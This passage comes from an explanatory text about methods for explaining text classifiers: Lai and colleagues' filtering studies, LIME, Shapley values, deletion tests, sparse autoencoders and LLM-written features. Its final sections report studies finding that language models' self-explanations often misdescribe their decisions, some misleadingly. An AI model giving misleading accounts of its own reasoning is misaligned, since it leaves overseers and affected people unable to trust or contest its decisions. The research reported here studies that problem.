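The second experiment tested the panel version with 161 people. Some saw the same 20 reviews as before, and filtering again made no significant difference to their accuracy. The others saw random selections of reviews, half of which again had wrong predictions, and filtering made a clear difference to this group's accuracy.

| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
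|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreed with correct predictions (calculated from the other rows) | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Lai and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on the fixed set to the reviews in it. In the first experiment, people had made most of their mistakes on two of the 20 reviews. The random selections represent reviews in general better, but the evidence for a benefit comes from a comparison of about 80 people.

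The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary use, because the program would make fewer mistakes. If people behaved as they did in the experiment and the program was right 85 per cent of the time, filtering would raise their accuracy from about 88 to 91 per cent.

Filtering probably helped because many of the words that had pushed the program towards wrong predictions were irrelevant to the quality of a film. When the prediction was wrong, only 36 per cent of the highlighted words supported the correct answer. After the program greyed out the irrelevant ones, the share rose to 44 per cent. The method depends on people knowing which words matter, which is easy with film reviews. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would work if the people giving opinions knew little about the subject.

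The panel version made people feel that they understood the program better, but it did not make the program seem more useful or the task more demanding. The researchers conclude that the higher usefulness ratings in the first experiment came from letting people influence the explanations.

### What filtering can hide

A filter that favours sensible words makes an explanation easier to accept, whether or not the model is trustworthy. For example, it would tend to grey out "Posting" and "Host", the words that revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on headers.

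Filtering can also make a correct prediction look wrong. In the earlier message about a cup of coffee, "coffee" cancelled out "cup", but most people would call "coffee" irrelevant to sport. If it were filtered out, the explanation would show only "cup", as strong evidence for hockey, beside a prediction of baseball.

Lai and colleagues' results include questionable omissions. In the critique-based version, the ten words that the program most often treated as irrelevant included "no", "not" and "bad", which all matter in a film review. People's disagreements with highlighted words were also unreliable, because people tended to reject words that pointed away from a review's overall sentiment, even when the display had correctly marked them as opposing evidence. The researchers therefore didn't train the second model on these disagreements, and used randomly chosen words as examples of irrelevant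 ones instead. A filter that followed people's objections would have removed much of the opposing evidence.

The higher ratings for understanding reflect how well participants thought they understood the program. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict what it would do, so a tidier explanation could raise the ratings without improving understanding. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) warn that people tend to overtrust explanations, and that following good practice in explaining AI can make deceptive explanations more convincing. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation, which varied in how selective they were and whether they contrasted the decision with an alternative, and found that their effectiveness depended on the situation and the person.

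Lai and colleagues acknowledge that selecting features conflicts with describing the model faithfully. They say the aim is to avoid overwhelming people, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see. They consider it debatable whether explanations must always be completely faithful, but say faithfulness is critical when the stakes are high or someone is trying to fix the model. Their display greys words out instead of deleting them, and they suggest it could also keep the original highlighting and add a second mark to the relevant words.

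Greying out words partly answers the objection, since a careful reader can still find "Posting". But a hurried reader may overlook grey words, as people in Carton and colleagues' study seemed to overlook unhighlighted text.

To help people find errors, Lai and colleagues propose using the opinions in the opposite way, to emphasise the words people find surprising. Someone debugging the newsgroup classifier would then see "posting" among the first words. They did not test this version, which would still depend on people's ideas of what is surprising.

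## Word lists for neural networks and language models

The film-review classifier whose highlighted words people filtered was a neural network. It did not compute its predictions by adding up a score for each word, so there were no word scores to display, and LIME had to estimate which words mattered.

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) divides a neural text classifier into two parts. The first turns the text into a row of numbers, called features. The second multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, much as logistic regression does. The sum is exact, but nobody chose what the features should measure. The researchers' networks had 30 features, each responding to sequences of two, three or four words. To interpret each feature, the researchers displayed the sequences that raised it most as a word cloud. One cloud included "love love", "love my" and "loves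 his". Online workers judged which class each cloud suggested, and the researchers could then switch off features that looked irrelevant.

Getting from internal numbers back to single words is harder, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Suppose a network gives these log-odds that a very short review is positive:

| Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | +2.0 |
| not | −0.5 |
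| not good | −2.0 |

Adding "good" to the empty text raises the log-odds by 2.0, but adding it to "not" lowers them by 1.5. If the model added up evidence word by word, both changes would equal the contribution of "good". Because they differ, a program that explains this model has to choose how to combine them into one contribution.

### How LIME builds a list

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues that exposed "Posting" and "Host", needs only the classifier's output. For a text, it works as follows:

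1. The program makes many versions of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the classifier on each version and records the probabilities.
3. It gives more influence to versions that are closer to the original text, using the same formula as locally weighted logistic regression.
4. It selects a fixed number of words that best account for the recorded probabilities, for example with the lasso.
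5. It fits a linear model that uses only those words, and displays their weights.

The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a program based on LIME, applies it to a newsgroup post about kidney stones. The classifier compresses each post into 100 numbers, so its score is not a sum of contributions from individual words. The classifier gave the post a 99.5 per cent probability of being about medicine. *TextExplainer* generated 5,000 distorted versions of the post, one of which begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". The words it highlighted included "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain".

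The fourth step selects features again, after the selections made in building the classifier. The program then refits the weights for the words it keeps, so asking for a longer list can change the weights of words that were already on it.

The list describes the small linear model, so it is informative about the classifier only if the small model imitates it well. eli5 measures this on additional distorted texts. In the kidney-stone example, the two models chose the same label 99 per cent of the time, with more weight given to texts closer to the original.

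The tutorial also shows how the method can fail. In one test, an artificial classifier labelled a text as medical if it contained "medication" or had an odd number of characters. The explanation included "medication" but not the length, and agreement fell to 79 per cent, which a careful user would take as a warning. In another test, the classifier used fragments of four or five letters. Agreement was 92 per cent and the highlighted words looked sensible, but they differed from the exact explanation, which the program could compute for this classifier. Deleting letters instead of words showed that only the first part of "medication" mattered. However, agreement then reached only 86 per cent even with 50,000 distorted texts, and explaining one post took longer than training the classifier. According to the tutorial, high agreement may just mean that the distorted texts were too similar to one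 another.

### Shapley values and the words "not good"

In naive Bayes, a word changes the total by the same amount whichever words it joins, so its Shapley value is easy to compute. In a neural network the change varies, and the program has to average it over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text:

Shapley value = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with the word) − f(S)]

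S is any set of words from the text that leaves out the word being scored, |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the number of words in the text. f is the model's output for a text containing only the words it is given. The fraction with factorials is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in S come before the word being scored.

Two words can be added in only two orders. "Good" changes the log-odds by +2.0 if it is added first and by −1.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25. "Not" changes them by −0.5 if added first and by −4.0 if added second, so its Shapley value is −2.25. The two values add up to −2.0, which is the difference in log-odds between "not good" and the empty text.

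The table compares these values with the scores two other methods give the same words. The LIME scores are based on the assumption that each one-word text counts twice as much as the empty text and the full text counts four times as much as the empty text.

| Method | not | good |
|---|---|---|
| Change caused by the word's presence in the full text | −4.00 | −1.50 |
| Shapley value | −2.25 | +0.25 |
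| LIME | −2.83 | −0.33 |

"Good" is evidence for a positive review by one method and against it by the other two. If LIME counted all four texts equally, its weights would match the Shapley values and its weight for "good" would change sign. The figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The first row gives the effect of removing one word from this review, while the Shapley value also takes account of artificial texts in which other words are missing too.

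For a text with 20 different words, the exact calculation would require the model to classify more than a million subsets. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, describe the shortcuts that the SHAP software uses. One samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results, and another passes contributions backwards through a neural network. (For decision trees, an exact method is fast enough.)

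Zia and Malik were more concerned with how the words are displayed. They plotted 200 influential words in each of Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian with standard plotting software, then had a text-recognition program read the labels. The program's character error rate was between 82 and 98 per cent, because the plotting software drew letters in the wrong order or failed to join them. The contributions were unaffected, but a reader could not tell which words they belonged to. A 2026 update to the plotting library fixed the default display for Arabic and Persian.

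### How much the methods disagree

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared the lists of important words that different methods produced for the same predictions. In one example, a review of a burrito restaurant, the ten words with the largest weights in a linear support vector machine and LIME's ten words had five in common. For BERT, they compared LIME's list with one based on attention, the internal weights that determine how much the network draws on each word. Those two lists shared only the word "enough", and the attention list included "me" and a full stop. Across three collections of reviews, the methods generally agreed least about neural networks, and they were not much more likely to agree on the top few words than on longer lists.

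Newer comparisons also find large differences. *PLEX* (2025) compared its method, which avoids deleting words, with LIME on an emotion-classification task. The two methods gave the same top word for nearly 80 per cent of texts, but the overlap was 55 per cent for the top two words and about 50 per cent for the top three. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on sentiment classification. Integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as a blank input gradually turns into the text, highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A method based on attention often gave high ranks to punctuation and stop words, and SHAP's results were noisy. The study preferred integrated gradients partly because its words matched human intuition, but an accurate list for a classifier that relied on "Posting" would be less intuitive.

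Two methods can also select many of the same features but rank them differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on credit data, but LIME's first feature was SHAP's eleventh. A display that showed only the top few features would hide most of this overlap.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods in which the median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement is often unsurprising because the methods measure different things, as they do for "not good". Disagreement is informative only when both methods explain the same output and treat missing words the same way. The paper also cites a proof that no method can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements, including that the contributions add up to the prediction. A better algorithm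 therefore can't remove the disagreement entirely.

Some of the variation comes from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of SHAP's top three features differed. Running SHAP again on the same model gave identical results, so random sampling did not cause the differences. Each list could be accurate for its own model, as with the classifiers that kept "stanley" or "cup".

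### Deletion tests

When lists disagree, researchers usually test which one reflects the model by deleting each list's words from the text and running the classifier again. The standard score, which the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes, is the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall counts as evidence of a more faithful explanation.

eli5 applies this test to the post about kidney stones. Removing "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" lowered the probability of medicine from 99.5 to 37.6 per cent. The words clearly mattered, but the classifier now considered Christianity the most likely topic, at 41.4 per cent, although nothing in the remaining text is about religion. The tutorial doesn't report what happened when six other words were removed, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from these particular words.

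The odd result points to the main weakness of deletion tests. A text with words deleted is unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier may respond to the unnatural text as well as to the loss of those words. LIME and SHAP depend on the same kind of text, so a deletion test can favour a list that reflects the classifier's response to unnatural text. Some researchers replace each deleted word with a marker to preserve the grammar, but a sentence full of markers is unusual too.

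Deletion can also miss important words. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the network to classify the review as positive, removing only one barely changes its output. Martens and Provost handle this case by finding minimal sets of words to remove together, but their method still requires altered texts.

Every test of faithfulness is indirect because nobody can observe a model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

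#### Building in part of the explanation

A designer can avoid some of this by changing the classifier. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) splits long documents into overlapping passages, usually of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and a neural network scores every passage for every class. In the simplest version, a document's score for a class is the highest score that any of its passages received for that class. The program can then show the passage that determined the result, without estimating which one it was.

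On the 20 Newsgroups collection, this classifier was 85.3 per cent accurate, compared with 84.8 per cent for an ordinary BERT classifier, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there. On a collection of European laws with more than 4,000 labels, its F1 score was lower, at 0.69 against 0.73. The exact explanation covers only whole passages, so Cadigan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find which words gave a passage its score.

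### Features that one model finds and another names

Instead of translating a network's internal numbers into words from the text, researchers can try to turn them into features that have a meaning of their own. A single internal number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training typically minimises:

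reconstruction error + λ × (|feature₁| + |feature₂| + |feature₃| + …)

The first term measures how well the features reproduce the original numbers. The second applies the lasso's penalty to how active the features are, which pushes most features' activity to zero for any given word. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, applies this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet and describes the result as an approximate decomposition of the model's activity.

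Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder to a classifier of news articles. The classifier represented each token as 768 numbers, and the autoencoder converted these into 6,144 features, of which eight were active at once. Their tool lets users rank the features by what the classifier does when they are active, such as how often it labels the article as sport or gets the label wrong. One of the top features for sport responded to match statistics.

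The tool doesn't name the features, so users have to work out their meaning from example texts. Five doctoral students who studied the interpretation of machine learning used it for half an hour. They found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning, and some did not respond as expected when the students typed in their own examples.

#### A classifier built on named features

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise AI-generated text and explain each decision. They extracted features from four layers of a language model. To name each feature, they gave Google's Gemini examples of texts in which the feature was more or less active, and Gemini wrote a description of up to 20 words.

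The researchers then checked the names by having Gemini estimate, from only a feature's description, how active the feature was in each of 50 other texts. They discarded any feature for which the correlation between the estimates and the real activity was below 0.7, and trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the rest. The program can explain a prediction by listing the features with the largest contributions, along with their names. These contributions add up exactly, as they do for words in a simpler model, so the uncertainty is in how accurately the names describe the features.

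The table gives F1 scores on texts like the training data and on a test set from other sources.

| Detector | Similar texts | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained as a detector | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Grammar, punctuation and similar features | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Named features taken from the neural detector | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Named features taken from the original language model | 0.91 | 0.92 |

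The best detector for new sources was therefore one that people could read. But it is a separate classifier that made different mistakes, so it doesn't explain the neural detector.

The researchers also trained detectors to recognise AI-written reviews of scientific papers. These are some of the strongest features, with the average change in log-odds that each caused. Positive figures are evidence of AI writing.

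| Name of the feature (shortened) | Effect | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asking for more detail or clarification | +1.00 | 1,400 | 79,922 |
| The word "thorough" | +0.99 | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| Double colons after bold section headers | +0.67 | 11 | 54,293 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | −0.92 | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion | −0.81 | 59,993 | 1,133 |

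A list like this can expose weak evidence, as "Posting" did. The double colons may be typical only of one model with one set of instructions, and Dugan and colleagues warn that such features may not carry over to other models or subjects. They leave the choice of features to the people who run the detector.

#### Do the names fit?

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether removing what a feature's name describes changes the classifier's output as the list predicts. They asked Gemini to reword a text to remove only that feature, then measured the change in output. This avoids the main weakness of deletion because the reworded text is still natural. The correlation between a feature's contribution and the measured change was about 0.80 for reviews of papers and between 0.41 and 0.62 for a mixed collection of texts. The rewording also altered other features somewhat, which may have lowered these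 correlations.

In an informal check, the researchers turned some of the names into exact search patterns. About half matched the feature's behaviour almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a feature might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the examples follows "Hello", the name will probably leave out that condition. It will still pass the test, because the test texts also contain no "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

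Unfiltered names are much worse. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 random features of Google's Gemma 3 model and their names in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. They found no coherent pattern in the texts that activated 155 of the features. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate name, or 11.5 per cent of the sample. The sample came from a single layer of one model, and other layers may do better. Even so, a classifier that used every feature with its published name would produce explanations that were mostly wrong or meaningless.

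A correct name doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained small classifiers on features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to judge sentences from film reviews. For one of these classifiers, SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked 116 features, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. They then increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model towards "wonderful" over "awful" as its next word. The correlation between a feature's rank and the size of this effect was at most 0.28, and none of the three methods reliably predicted its direction.

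This was a demanding test, since the rankings explained the small classifier and the measurements were of GPT-2 itself. But it shows that agreement between methods doesn't establish that they are right. The researchers also edited sentences to test whether the methods could identify the features that changed. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, the methods ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52 per cent, about the same as guessing.

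### Features that a language model proposes

A language model can also write the features in advance as questions about the text, so nobody has to guess what an internal number means. In an early example of this approach, the Text Bottleneck Model, a language model proposed concepts such as "service" or "food quality", then proposed more after seeing the texts that the classifier got most wrong. *ClinStructor* (2025) points out that the Text Bottleneck Model was evaluated only on simple tasks with about 250 examples each, and that the repeated rounds were expensive.

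In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) tested a similar method at Amazon Web Services. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no features for a task and then decided which applied to each text. A logistic regression learned a weight for every answer. Over 15 rounds, Claude received feedback on which features had helped and which classes the regression had confused, and replaced the least useful features.

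One feature for recognising emotions treated a negation followed by a positive word, such as "not great", as a sign of sarcasm. No list of single words could show this pattern. Readers can follow the whole calculation because they can see all ten features, the answers for a text and the weights.

The researchers used 500 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of test examples that each method classified correctly, averaged over three ways of dividing the data.

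| Task | Bag of words | Ten features, first attempt | Ten features after 15 rounds | Claude classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion in comments (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Each test set had only 100 examples, so differences of two or three points mean little. The eight-point gap on news topics is more convincing, and suggests that the answers to ten questions leave out information Claude can use when it reads the article itself. On credit risk, the direct method labelled about 80 per cent of applicants as risky when only half were, and classifying from the features avoided this bias.

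Butler and colleagues did not check whether Claude answered the questions correctly. They say the answers need separate validation, because a wrong answer goes straight into the calculation. An explanation might therefore report that a comment contains sarcasm when it doesn't. To check a feature such as whether a comment expresses regret, a person has to read the comment. The credit features are easier to verify because most are thresholds, such as fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts, that a person can compare with the applicant's record.

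### Words that a language model names itself

The simplest way to get a word list from a language model is to have it classify a text and then ask which words mattered most. The answer is also generated text, and it is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its decision.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested such answers on two versions of Tulu 2, an open model built on Llama 2. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding how two sentences relate, and identifying news topics. After the model named one word, they replaced it with a marker and asked for the classification again in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

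| Model and stage | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Smaller model, after training | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| Larger model, before training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| Larger model, after training | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

The training taught the models to name the word whose removal most lowered the probability of their own answer. It helped in five of the six cases. Training on the correct labels for the tasks did not have the same effect, so the improvement didn't come from better classification.

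The low scores make the original explanations look worse than they were, because for most tweets no single word would have passed the test. In a sample of tweets, even the most influential word changed the label only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one. The words the models chose changed it 12 and 13 per cent of the time on the same sample, so the models often named a less influential word.

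Tulu 2 dates from 2023, so these figures may not apply to current models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studied newer models, which explained their decisions in free text instead of naming words. Other models read each explanation and tried to predict what the model that wrote it would do in related cases. The explanations improved these predictions overall, but about 7 per cent of those from leading models were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15 per cent for two small models. Readers cannot tell which explanations are misleading, so even explanations that are usually helpful can be a poor basis for contesting a single decision.

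*NeuroFaith* (2025) proposes comparing a model's explanation with its internal activity. The method extracts the concepts from the explanation and tests whether each one matters inside the model. For a news article, the explanation included "sport event" and "athletic competition", and both mattered. For a contract clause, two of the three concepts mattered. These examples don't show how often explanations include the right concepts.

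Such estimates also depend on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examined models' written reasoning in 10,276 cases with a known influence on the answer. One automatic judge rated the reasoning faithful in 82.6 per cent of these cases, and a stricter one in 69.7 per cent.
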